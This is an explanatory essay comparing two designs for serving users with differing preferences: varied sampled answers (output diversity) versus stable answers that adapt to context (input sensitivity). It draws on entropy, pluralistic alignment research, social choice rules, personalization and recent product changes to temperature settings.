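# Output diversity and input sensitivity: two designs for serving users with different preferences

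## Where variety in a model's answers comes from

A large language model may serve millions of people, who often want different things from the same request. Someone who types "suggest a dinner for tonight" may eat no meat, have twenty minutes and no oven, or be bored with their usual cooking. A developer can deal with this in two ways. One design keeps the model's answers varied, so that a person who repeats a request, or sends several copies at once, gets different responses. The other gives nearly the same answer each time to the same input, but changes that answer substantially depending on the information it has about the user and the situation.

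The first design relies on *output diversity*, how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same input many times. The second relies on *input sensitivity*, how much the answers change with the user, the instructions and the situation that the input describes. *Context* here means everything a model receives besides the request itself, such as earlier conversation, stored memories, a user profile or a company's instructions. Both properties make answers vary, and an observer who sees only the answers given to many users cannot tell which property caused the variation.

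### Scores, probabilities and the draw

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, from a fixed list that typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a score for every token on the list, and the scores are converted into probabilities that add up to one. A second procedure, the decoder, then picks a token and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model in effect assigns a probability to every answer it could write for a given input. *Sampling* means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities.

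Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give an example with invented numbers. A customer-support agent, meaning a language model that can also take actions, has received a refund complaint and has four possible next moves, each treated as one token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, passing the case to a human 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. The probability of each move is proportional to exp(z/T), where z is its score and T is the *temperature*, a setting the operator chooses. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 87%. At 2, it falls to 45%, and the probability of refusing rises to 8%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring move approaches 100%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, makes no random draw.

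Temperature rescales the scores a model has already computed. It flattens or sharpens the probabilities without changing their ranking, and it applies the same rule to every user. Context changes the scores themselves. If the input also includes the fact that an agent has already looked up the order, the model computes different scores. Raising the temperature therefore adds variety without making the answer fit the user any better. Very high settings largely remove the differences that context made, because every token becomes about equally likely for every user.

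### Stable answers and identical text

The second design calls for a concentrated distribution, in which nearly all the probability for a given input is on one kind of answer. Engineers sometimes want bit-for-bit reproducibility, where the same input always yields exactly the same text. The two properties are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the other.

Computers produce "random" numbers with a deterministic procedure that starts from a chosen number, the seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that sampling with a fixed seed gives the same text on every run, provided the model, input and numerical conditions also stay fixed. The distribution that text is sampled from may still be wide, so with another seed the support agent might have passed the complaint to a human.

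Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports the reverse case. Researchers at the AI company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed because the number of requests a server handles at once affects the order in which it adds up numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the number of requests no longer affected the results, all 1,000 responses matched.

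Rounding can make the difference between a model answering "Queens, New York" and "New York City", which few people would call different answers. It can also have larger effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) documents cases, in models that reason at length before they answer, where a tiny early difference grows into a different line of reasoning and affects accuracy. Still, a measure of variety for people with different preferences should count kinds of answer, since ten wordings of the same lentil soup recipe give a cook no more choice than one.

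### Splitting the variety in two

Take one request, say the dinner question, and let many users send it. Write Y for the kind of answer a user gets and U for that user's context. The total variety in the answers splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y;U) + H(Y|U)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all kinds of answer, where p is the probability of each kind. The entropy is zero if everyone gets the same kind of answer and one bit if the answers are split evenly between two kinds. H(Y) measures the variety across all answers, regardless of who received which.

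H(Y|U) is the entropy that remains in the model's answers when the context stays fixed, averaged over users. It corresponds to output diversity, which is how much the answers would vary if one person sent the same request repeatedly with nothing else changed.

I(Y;U) is the mutual information between answer and context. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (2022) defines mutual information as the drop in the entropy of one variable when the other becomes known. Here it measures how much of the variety comes from context, so it corresponds to input sensitivity. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) apply the same identity to the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They illustrate the term with the task of guessing which of 64 inputs produced a piece of reasoning. The guess is often right if the reasoning depends on the input,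 but right only one time in 64 if it does not.

Suppose that 60% of a population want answer A and 40% want answer B. One model ignores the user and samples, giving A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Another model infers from each user's context which answer that user wants, and always gives it. Across the population, both models give A 60% of the time and have a total variety of 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4), or 0.971 bits. That variety comes entirely from randomness in the first model and entirely from context in the second.

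| Model | Overall mix of A and B | Total variety, H(Y) | From context | Leftover randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the user and samples | 60/40 | 0.971 bits | 0 | 0.971 |
| Gives each user the answer they want | 60/40 | 0.971 bits | 0.971 | 0 |
| Leans partly on context | 60/40 | 0.971 bits | 0.185 | 0.786 |

The two designs are the ends of a range, and the third row shows a model in between. This model gives A with probability 0.8 to users who want A and 0.3 to users who want B. The overall mix is again 60/40, but about four fifths of the variety is still due to chance.

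The second model depends on context that reveals which answer each user wants. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) point out in *When to Ask a Question* that a deterministic model's answers cannot vary more across users than the information it has learned about them does. In their setting, a model asks each user some yes-or-no questions about their preferences, counts the yeses and noes, and infers the rest. Two questions let it sort users into three groups (two yeses, two noes, or one of each), so it can give at most three different outputs. A deterministic model that asks nothing and has no user profile gives everyone the same output. A sampling model does not have this limit, because its variety does not depend on information about the user.

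You cannot tell from a single answer which term produced it, and people who develop prompts for a living run into this problem. Participants in the study behind *Beyond One Output* (2026) warned that one output gives a misleading picture of a model. One of them had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand. They wanted to know how much the outputs varied for one input, and whether the differences they saw between two prompts were real or noise.

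### Per-input and across-input diversity

Researchers distinguished the two kinds of variety before anyone presented them as a choice between designs. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared two models that summarise Reddit posts. One had learned by imitating example summaries. The other had gone through a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model at temperature 1. Per-input diversity is the diversity within each set of 16, averaged over the posts. Across-input diversity is the diversity of the pool of 500 formed by taking the first summary of each post.

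They scored diversity in three ways: by counting distinct word sequences, by comparing meanings with a sentence-similarity model, and by checking how often one summary contradicted or implied another. On the first two measures, the RLHF model had much lower per-input diversity than the imitation model and slightly lower across-input diversity. The third measure showed no meaningful difference in either kind of diversity. So the size of the loss depends on what counts as a different answer, just as H(Y) depends on how finely one divides answers into kinds.

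Across-input diversity resembles the total, H(Y), more than it resembles input sensitivity, because the pool of 500 summaries contains random variation as well as variation due to the posts. The inputs were also different posts to summarise, rather than requests from users with different wishes about the same post, so a model could score well by summarising each post accurately while ignoring the reader. Kirk and colleagues showed that the same training can change per-input and across-input diversity by very different amounts.

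Conditional entropy terms such as H(Y|U) can also be used to compare model outputs with human writing. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, measured how much text varies beyond what the preceding input explains, using model families with public training data, including OLMo and Pythia. In every family, the models' outputs varied less than their training data, regardless of model size, text length or decoding method.

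### Three kinds of pluralism

Entropy measures how much answers differ, not whether they differ in the right ways. The second question is the concern of *pluralistic alignment*, the effort to make a model serve people with different values and preferences rather than one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three things a pluralistic model might do, and researchers in the field still use its terms.

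Under *Overton pluralism*, the model sets out the range of reasonable views in a single answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model must answer faithfully from whichever perspective it is asked to take. Under *distributional pluralism*, views appear across many answers as often as they do in a chosen population.

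Wu and Bodhwani's survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (October 2026) shows how the three differ on one question: should the city expand car-free streets? An Overton test checks whether the answer covers the positions people hold, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions, or keeping current access. A steerable test sets a condition, such as putting access for people with limited mobility first, and checks whether the answer follows it coherently. A distributional test checks whether the model's answers match the share of people who hold each position. If 50%, 30% and 20% of residents hold the three positions, the model's answers should be split in the same proportions.

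The survey also tightens the original definitions. Anyone claiming pluralism has to specify whose views set the standard, since a national average and a single age group are different targets. Adding views to an answer does not make it more pluralistic if nobody holds them, and a concentrated distribution can be right where the population agrees. Most of the eligible work that Wu and Bodhwani found concerns the steerable and distributional kinds, with 16 and 18 entries respectively, compared with four for the Overton kind.

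Steerable pluralism fits the second design because it requires answers that change with the context. Distributional pluralism fits the first most naturally. Its test repeats one question many times without context, and only a model that varies its answers can match a divided population. The model in the 60/40 example that gives each user the answer they want would also match the population's shares, but only when its answers are added up over all the users. Without any context, it would have to fall back on its *default behaviour*, which is what it does when the request states no perspective and the model has no information about the user.

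Overton pluralism is compatible with both designs. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes variety across several responses from several perspectives within one response. A model that includes several perspectives in each response could give every user the same balanced overview every time, so that H(Y) is zero, and still cover every reasonable view. That would suit the second design as a default for users the model knows nothing about. A developer can also use the first design to produce such an overview. Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing many samples from a model and training it to merge them into one answer.

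A model can match the overall split of preferences while getting each group's preferences wrong. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still produces the correct overall split of 50/50. The entropy identity would not reveal the error either, because the model's answers depend on the group just as strongly as people's preferences do, but in the wrong direction. *Steerability*, a model's ability to adopt a perspective or preference faithfully when its context calls for it, is therefore a stronger property than input sensitivity.

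### Both properties, or neither

The two terms of the identity can vary separately, and Wang and colleagues distinguish four combinations in the reasoning of AI agents. Reasoning is "diverse" if it depends on the input and also varies within each input, and "compressed" if it depends on the input but hardly varies within each one. In "template collapse", the text varies on any one input but is much the same across inputs. In the fourth combination, the model produces a fixed text regardless of the input. The researchers regard diverse reasoning as the goal. They found that mutual information correlated positively with final performance (+0.39), while entropy had a weak negative correlation (−0.11 to −0.14). Their tasks, which included puzzles, mathematics and web navigation, had clear definitions of success, so these figures do not settle how much randomness is good for users whose tastes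 differ.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, make the corresponding point about perspectives. Models vary in how narrow their defaults are and in how well they can be steered away from them, and neither property implies the other. Their example is a recipe assistant that suggests dishes with animal products until the context shows that the user is vegan, then switches to vegan dishes. Its default may be narrow, but Dierking and colleagues consider that an acceptable starting point because context can override it. An assistant with the opposite profile would suggest a different dish on every request but keep including meat after the user mentioned being vegan.

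## The case for keeping answers varied

The case for output diversity is that many requests come with no useful context, and some purposes call for different answers even when the model knows who is asking. A narrow default does little harm when context can override it. Researchers began to argue for diversity after noticing how little variety some models had left.

### How the worry began

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture who writes as Janus, is an early description of *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's answers on one or a few of the many valid ones. Janus compared two OpenAI models: davinci, a *base model* trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-002, which had also gone through *post-training* to make it follow instructions and produce preferred answers. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave very similar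 replies even at a temperature of 1, mostly that there is no one answer. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense.

The question about bugs was a less extreme case than it looked. A reader checked the probabilities and found that about 36% of replies would open in the "no simple answer" style, while about half would just affirm that bugs are real.

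The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus later added a correction, citing several credible sources who said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. A comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* relays OpenAI's own account, which lists the model under FeedME, a supervised method in which the model imitates answers written by people and model answers that raters scored highly. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which had higher entropy than base models. Janus's observations still hold, but they are not evidence against RLHF in particular.

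### Users the model knows nothing about

Someone who asks only for a dinner idea has told the model nothing about their tastes. If tastes differ and the model always gives the same answer, it fails the same people every time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, write that under current training "disagreement collapses into the majority signal and minority perspectives are discounted".

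The model's answers collapse into one in two steps. First, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a single score to each answer so that differences in score predict the comparisons. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, A's score ends up higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the gap still reflects how divided the raters were. Further training then pushes the model towards the highest score, and the size of the gap matters little. The model moves towards always answering A whether a narrow majority or nearly all of the raters preferred it.

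Training can favour one answer even when most people prefer another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while the other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Standard RLHF in effect uses the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many pairwise comparisons it wins. Red wins seven, blue six and green two, so training favours red although three of the five people like blue best.

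Varying the answers gives every user some chance of getting a suitable one. Always giving the most popular answer would satisfy more people on any single request, so the case for variety depends on a view about fairness between users. Its defenders have to hold that it matters which users go without a suitable answer, as well as how many do.

### Preferences about the whole set of answers

Suppose ten thousand people each ask a model to name a new café. If they saw the options in private, they might all slightly prefer the same name, but they would all be worse off if the model gave it to everyone. How well a name serves each person depends on which names the others receive, and a reward that scores one answer at a time can't account for that.

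Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, pointed out in a comment on *Mysteries of mode collapse* that the reward in RLHF is a function R(prompt, completion), where the completion is the model's answer. The reward therefore cannot depend on what else the model tends to produce. Human preferences do depend on this, he wrote, because "the model operates in a world containing other copies of itself". He gave the example of copies that run in parallel so that someone can pick the best result. The café case extends this reasoning from one user's samples to the answers a whole society receives.

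The mathematics is short. If a model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), its expected reward is

Σ π(y|x) × R(x, y)

Expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards for the possible answers, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. The model therefore does best by always giving the top-scoring answer. If one café name scores 0.90 and twenty others score 0.88, the optimal model gives all ten thousand people the first name. Varying the answer does equally well only when the top scores tie exactly. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, which preserves some variety. But as Maura-Rivero and colleagues note, the penalty only keeps the model closer to its starting point, which may not reflect what people want either.

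If a user asks whether something is true and the model puts the probability at 80%, Christiano wanted it to answer "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" four times out of five. He did not conclude that models should randomise in general. He also thought OpenAI could reasonably decide how urgent the problem was based on how often customers cared about it. His comment establishes that the usual reward cannot represent a preference about the mix of answers. He left open the empirical question of how many people have such preferences and how strong they are.

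### Finding out what one wants

A model can fit an answer to a user only if the user has a preference it could learn. Someone planning a garden, a speech or a career change may not have one yet. They find out that they dislike formal hedges, or want the speech to be funny, by seeing a version that is wrong. A model that depends on context can't help here, because no profile or memory can contain a preference the user hasn't formed. Offering alternatives gives the user something to react to.

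Halpern and colleagues propose training several versions of a model, each on a different but coherent reading of human preferences. The system could then show the user a slate with one answer from each version, which they recommend for open-ended advice, policy deliberation and brainstorming. Users could also pick the version that matches their taste. The reported tests measure how well the versions together reproduce the disagreements among raters. They do not measure whether seeing a slate helps people learn what they want, though ordinary experience of shopping or editing makes this plausible.

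The argument doesn't require randomness either. A model that gives the same answer every time could include four contrasting garden plans in that answer. It would fail only the user who rejects all four and asks again without adding any information. Output diversity helps that user, and it also helps when the alternatives are too long to fit in one answer, as with opening chapters of a novel.

### A lottery among views

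Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Maura-Rivero and colleagues observe that training a language model does something similar, because it converts recorded preferences into probabilities over answers. Social choice theorists have long studied rules that output probabilities instead of a single winner, and one of these rules guarantees minorities a share of the probability.

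The *random dictatorship* rule draws one member of the population at random and adopts that person's favourite option. With a new draw for each request, a population split 60/40 between A and B gets A 60% of the time and B 40%, which is the same as distributional pluralism. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) applies the rule to language models and proves that it satisfies all four of the paper's fairness and robustness conditions, including that each group's share of the answers should match its share of the population.

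The rule also gives nobody a reason to lie. If the draw picks you, your stated favourite decides the outcome; otherwise, your statement has no effect. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a 1977 result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, random dictatorships are the only rules that give nobody a reason to lie and also respect unanimous wishes. The paper studies a narrower range of preferences, where other rules also meet both conditions.

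The philosopher John Broome makes a moral argument for lotteries. When more people have a claim to a scarce good, such as a medical treatment, than can receive it, a lottery respects every claim by giving each person a chance, whereas a fixed rule ignores some claims. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) applies this argument to automated decisions and adds that a deterministic choice overstates how certain the predictions behind it are. Answers are not scarce in the way medical treatments are, because a model can give every user a different one. But a model that cannot tell its users apart has only one default way of treating them all, and that default is scarce. The analogy therefore holds for requests that come without context and weakens as users provide more of it.

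The *maximal lottery*, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend, does not always protect minorities. It is a set of probabilities that no other set beats in an average majority vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if one answer beats each of the others by majority, that answer gets all the probability, and that the lottery mixes answers when majorities run in a circle. For example, suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

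| Rule | Five people, three of whom like blue best | Ana, Bob and Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, as in standard RLHF | Red every time | A tie, which accidents of training settle |
| Maximal lottery | Blue every time | One third each |
| Random dictatorship | Blue 60%, red 40% | One third each |

Only the last rule gives the two people who like red best a share because they exist, and not because the majority is confused.

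A random dictatorship is also hard to learn from the data developers usually collect. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that no method can recover one from pairwise comparisons alone. If half of a population ranks three colours red, green, blue and the other half ranks them blue, green, red, every comparison between two colours comes out 50/50. The same is true of a population spread evenly over all six possible rankings. The two populations therefore produce the same comparison data, even though green is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of a third of the people in the second.

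Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for a weaker goal, pairwise calibration. Their system holds several reward functions, each with a weight. For any two answers, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher should equal the share of raters who prefer it. The system trains one version of the model on each function, then draws a version at random, in proportion to its weight, for each request. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in inverse proportion to the tolerated error, and that a developer can remove the most extreme functions with a limited loss of accuracy. Without this removal, a calibrated system would sometimes have to express views that nearly everyone rejects.

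Proportional draws can still miss good compromises. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite dish, worth 1 to that person and 0 to the others, and all ten rate lentil soup at 0.9. A random dictatorship, which serves the favourite of one person chosen at random, never serves the soup, so the mean value is 0.1 instead of 0.9. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies such losses formally and finds cases in which the gap between the best achievable welfare and the welfare under the rule grows in proportion to the number of options.

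### Tasks that need a spread

Some tasks need a varied set of answers. A social scientist who uses a model to stand in for a thousand survey respondents wants its answers to vary as people's would. If the real population splits 60/40, a model that always gives the most likely answer will give the majority's answer all thousand times, even though each reply is individually the best guess. A team that sends the same brainstorming request to fifty copies of a model also needs variety, since fifty copies of one idea are no more useful than one.

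*Generative AI mode collapse*, an undated page on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, claims that post-training has made models worse for psychology and economics experiments on simulated people. It suggests that developers tolerate this because the improvement in the typical answer is immediately visible, while the loss of variety "can only be seen corpus-wide and not on initial casual use". The page gives no measurements to support this, but the explanation fits how people use these models, seeing one answer at a time.

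A defender of the other design might suggest describing each respondent in the context, with an age, a job and a political outlook, but input sensitivity would then supply only part of the variation the scientist needs. Halpern and colleagues point out that demographic and ideological attributes explain only some of the differences between raters, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. A model that gave one fixed answer per description would make each group look more unanimous than it is, so some randomness has to remain even when the context describes the respondent.

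### The person who draws the wrong answer

The main objection to varying answers is that a user who wants B, asks once and receives A gains nothing from other people receiving B. Proportional sampling can even satisfy fewer people. In the 60/40 population, a model that always answers A gives 60% of users what they want. A model that samples in proportion satisfies 60% of those who want A and 40% of those who want B, which is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52% of all users. Very small groups gain little in exchange, because a view held by one person in a hundred appears in one answer in a hundred. Sorensen and colleagues list this proportionality among the limitations of distributional pluralism.

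The objection is weaker when a user asks repeatedly. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) contrasts an online shop, which ranks the same products many times a day at low stakes, with a single job opening. Fair chances lead to roughly fair outcomes over many draws, but not in a single draw. By the same reasoning, a person who asks for a dinner idea every evening will get their share of suitable ones, while a person who asks once how to word a letter to an estranged brother may by bad luck get an unsuitable answer.

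The fuller reply is that variety benefits the population as a whole. Halpern and colleagues defend proportional sampling because, over many requests, it "maintains population-level diversity". People benefit from living among cafés with different names and neighbours who have heard different arguments, whichever answer they themselves received. On this view, judging a draw by whether it served the person who made the request is a mistake, like judging a single vaccination by whether it benefited the person who had it.

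This argument abandons the claim that random variation serves each user's own preferences. Some users would get a worse answer for everyone's benefit, usually without being told, and they may not agree to that. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed people about how to handle disagreements between equally good machine-learning models, and participants strongly disliked resolving them at random. The survey concerned decisions about people rather than replies to requests, so the finding applies only loosely here.

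The reply also leaves no need for a lottery where context reveals what each person wants. But it still applies fully in cases like the café, where everyone's individual wishes lead to the same answer. A model that tailored its answer perfectly to each of the ten thousand owners would give them all the same name.

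## The case for stable answers that respond to the user

Defenders of input sensitivity object that, under output diversity, a user can get an unsuitable answer by chance. They want answers to change only when something relevant about the person or the situation changes.

### Variation that follows the user's needs

Suppose the model now has a profile of each user in the earlier population, where 60% want answer A and 40% want answer B. The profiles point to the right answer for 80% of the people in each group. The model can give its best guess every time, or it can assign a probability to each answer and sample from those probabilities.

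| Model | Satisfied, of those who want A | Satisfied, of those who want B | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the profile, always answers A | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Ignores the profile, samples 60/40 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Reads the profile, samples by the odds | 74% | 61% | 69% |
| Reads the profile, gives its best guess | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Sampling still satisfies fewer people when the model has a user's profile, because it sometimes gives the user the answer that is less likely to suit them.

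A model designed to give stable answers can still vary its suggestions when the context changes. If a user asks for a dinner idea two nights in a row and the model has a record of suggesting lentil soup the first night, the second request is a different input even if the wording is the same. When a user asks for something else within a conversation, the input includes the suggestion they just rejected. A team that runs fifty copies of a model can give each copy a different brief. Someone has to supply this context, however, so a user who has turned memory off will get the same dinner suggestion on the second night.

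### Treating like cases alike

If two tenants with identical leases and the same broken boiler ask whether to withhold their rent, a model that varies its answers might tell one to withhold it and the other to keep paying and complain in writing. Where withholding rent is grounds for eviction, the first tenant may lose their home because of a random draw, and nobody could give them a reason for the different advice.

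The moral case for lotteries does not apply here, because the model could have given both tenants the better answer. The complaint is much weaker when the possible answers are equally good, since nobody is wronged by getting soup while a neighbour gets curry.

The principle also limits input sensitivity. Tenants in different countries should get different advice because the law differs, but a tenant's surname should not change the advice. Stability alone does not ensure that people in the same situation get the same answer, because it guarantees the same answer only for the same input, and two people rarely describe the same situation in the same words.

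### Behaviour that people can test

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 1,000 times. A tester who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, and would need to ask about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If a million people then ask the question, about 1,000 of them will get the dangerous answer. If the model always gives the same kind of answer, the tester can learn from one request what kind of answer all million people will get.

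Auditors also look for unfair treatment by changing one detail, such as the name in a question about a loan, while keeping the rest fixed. With a stable model, an auditor can tell from two requests whether changing the name changes the answer to that question. If a varied model recommends the loan 60% of the time for one name and 50% for the other, the auditor needs about 390 requests per name to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level.

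With input sensitivity, testers can repeat each prompt fewer times, but they have more contexts to cover. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a user can combine in more than a million ways, and a tester can try only a few of them.

### Defaults that users can override

Dierking and colleagues accept their recipe assistant's narrow default because a vegan can override it. They also say that if a model were perfectly steerable, personalization would only require identifying the user and their preferences, representing a viewpoint would only require naming it, and following a developer's rulebook would only require finding the rule that applies. A developer could build one model and adapt it entirely through the text it receives.

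This works only if the override succeeds, and Dierking and colleagues found in their own experiments that one-sided training makes overrides less reliable. The user also has to ask for the override. A vegan knows about their diet and can mention it. But Dierking and colleagues point out that a default can also take the form of framing, such as which views an answer mentions or how the model responds to an ambiguous question. A user who reads a one-sided account of rent control may not notice what is missing, and so has no reason to ask for it. The argument that narrow defaults are harmless is therefore stronger for recipes and tone than for contested questions.

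### Gârbacea's case against the average user

In the June position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) calls for more than defaults that users can override. She argues that standard training combines the choices of a few thousand raters into one reward and so serves an "average user" who may not exist. She calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in a single size.

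Her argument combines two different failures. If some people want one paragraph and others want five, a model that averages them writes three and suits neither group. But in her own example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, so the model learns to be direct and suits the majority well. The claim that it serves nobody well becomes plausible across many such choices. If users split 60/40 on ten unrelated traits, only about six in 1,000 would be in the majority on all ten. Real traits tend to go together, so the true share would be higher.

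Gârbacea's premise comes from social choice theory. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. No such rule can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's views of those two, and avoid giving one person the final word. The theorem concerns rankings, while RLHF works with continuous scores, so Gârbacea uses it as motivation rather than proof. She draws the weaker lesson that every way of pooling preferences involves a choice of values.

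A model can give each user a different answer without pooling their preferences, but someone still has to set limits that apply to everyone. Gârbacea would let models adapt freely in style, tone, length, format and level of expertise, because these mainly affect the user. For value-laden topics and vulnerable users, she wants safeguards such as letting people see and correct what the system has inferred about them. She would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the protection of third parties the same for everyone. She wants open deliberation to settle these limits, which would still require a collective choice of values.

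One of her examples shows how hard it is to separate style from facts. She treats preferences for confident assertions and for acknowledged uncertainty as equally legitimate. But if the evidence makes something 80% likely, a model that presents it as certain because the user prefers confidence has changed the factual claim as well as the style.

Gârbacea also describes personalization as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that users with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses. In the table above, however, acting on profiles that are right 80% of the time raises satisfaction in the minority from 0% to 80% but lowers it in the majority from 100% to 80%. For her claim to hold, the profiles must be nearly perfect, or the model must keep to the majority's answer until it has strong evidence about the user. She does recommend caution when the system is unsure. She also cites gains of 15–30%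 for personalized models on LaMP, a 2024 benchmark, but these are overall gains, so some users may still have been worse off.

She disputes the standard objection that fitting a model to billions of users would cost too much. She points out that a technique called LoRA can store each user's adjustments in a small set of extra parameters, and that a 2023 system served thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. Preferences can also be put in the model's context, which needs no extra parameters, but she thinks text changes a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning. New users remain a problem because the system has no data about them.

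The argument about testing can also be used against Gârbacea. If every user gets a model that behaves differently, regulators may be unable to hold the models to a shared standard. Gârbacea calls this a false dichotomy, because models can personalize style while keeping common commitments to accuracy and safety. She adds that pooled models already behave inconsistently across users. Her reply works for the commitments that stay fixed. For everything else, an auditor has to check how the model adapts, so she wants systems to store preferences in a form people can read.

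Her answer on manipulation is weaker. Critics fear that a model with a detailed profile could exploit the user's weaknesses. She replies that giving everyone a model tuned to the majority also manipulates people, by homogenizing them. But a shared default contains no information about one person's fears, so it cannot exploit them in the same way. She accepts that the danger is real and proposes user control and adversarial testing to contain it.

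### The design in current products

ChatGPT's memory works largely by adding to the context. According to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?*, the system may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, as it does with custom instructions, which a user writes once. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, but the system can update details from past chats. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that users can read and correct a summary sorted into categories such as work and travel.

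In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) see such features as giving some control to people who otherwise have little influence over a model's design. The control is incomplete, because users who want to know why an answer changed may not find out. OpenAI may list the chats, files or instructions that contributed to a reply under "Sources", but it warns that the list may not include every factor.

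Memory does not always make answers fit the user, either. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, while factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. The system therefore recalls facts more reliably than it follows preferences.

Developers who build on these models set the models' personality and style with written instructions, which can override a narrow default. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra tends to write detailed, formatted answers and may repeat phrases across sessions, and it recommends that developers who want something else specify it.

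Developers have largely lost the other control, temperature. Anthropic has rejected non-default temperatures on its new Opus models since Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 16, 2026. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends prompting instead, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for models released in November, also tells developers to omit the setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 models do not support temperature while reasoning is on, and developers cannot turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra.

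Google deprecated the setting on July 21 (TechDevNotes, 2026). The change applies to all later Gemini models, including Gemini 4 Argon, which was released on October 13 (Google, 2026). With Gemini 3, Google had already removed the option to request several candidate answers at once.

Some companies still let developers set the temperature. DeepSeek's *The Temperature Parameter* recommends 0 for coding and mathematics, 1.3 for general conversation and 1.5 for poetry. Cohere also lets developers set a seed, which it suggests for debugging and testing.

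When a company removes the temperature setting, the model can still sample at a setting the company has chosen, so its answers may still vary. Developers then have to use context to keep answers consistent as well as to adapt them. Google advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text that a developer places before the user's request. The remaining variation depends on the company's training and settings.

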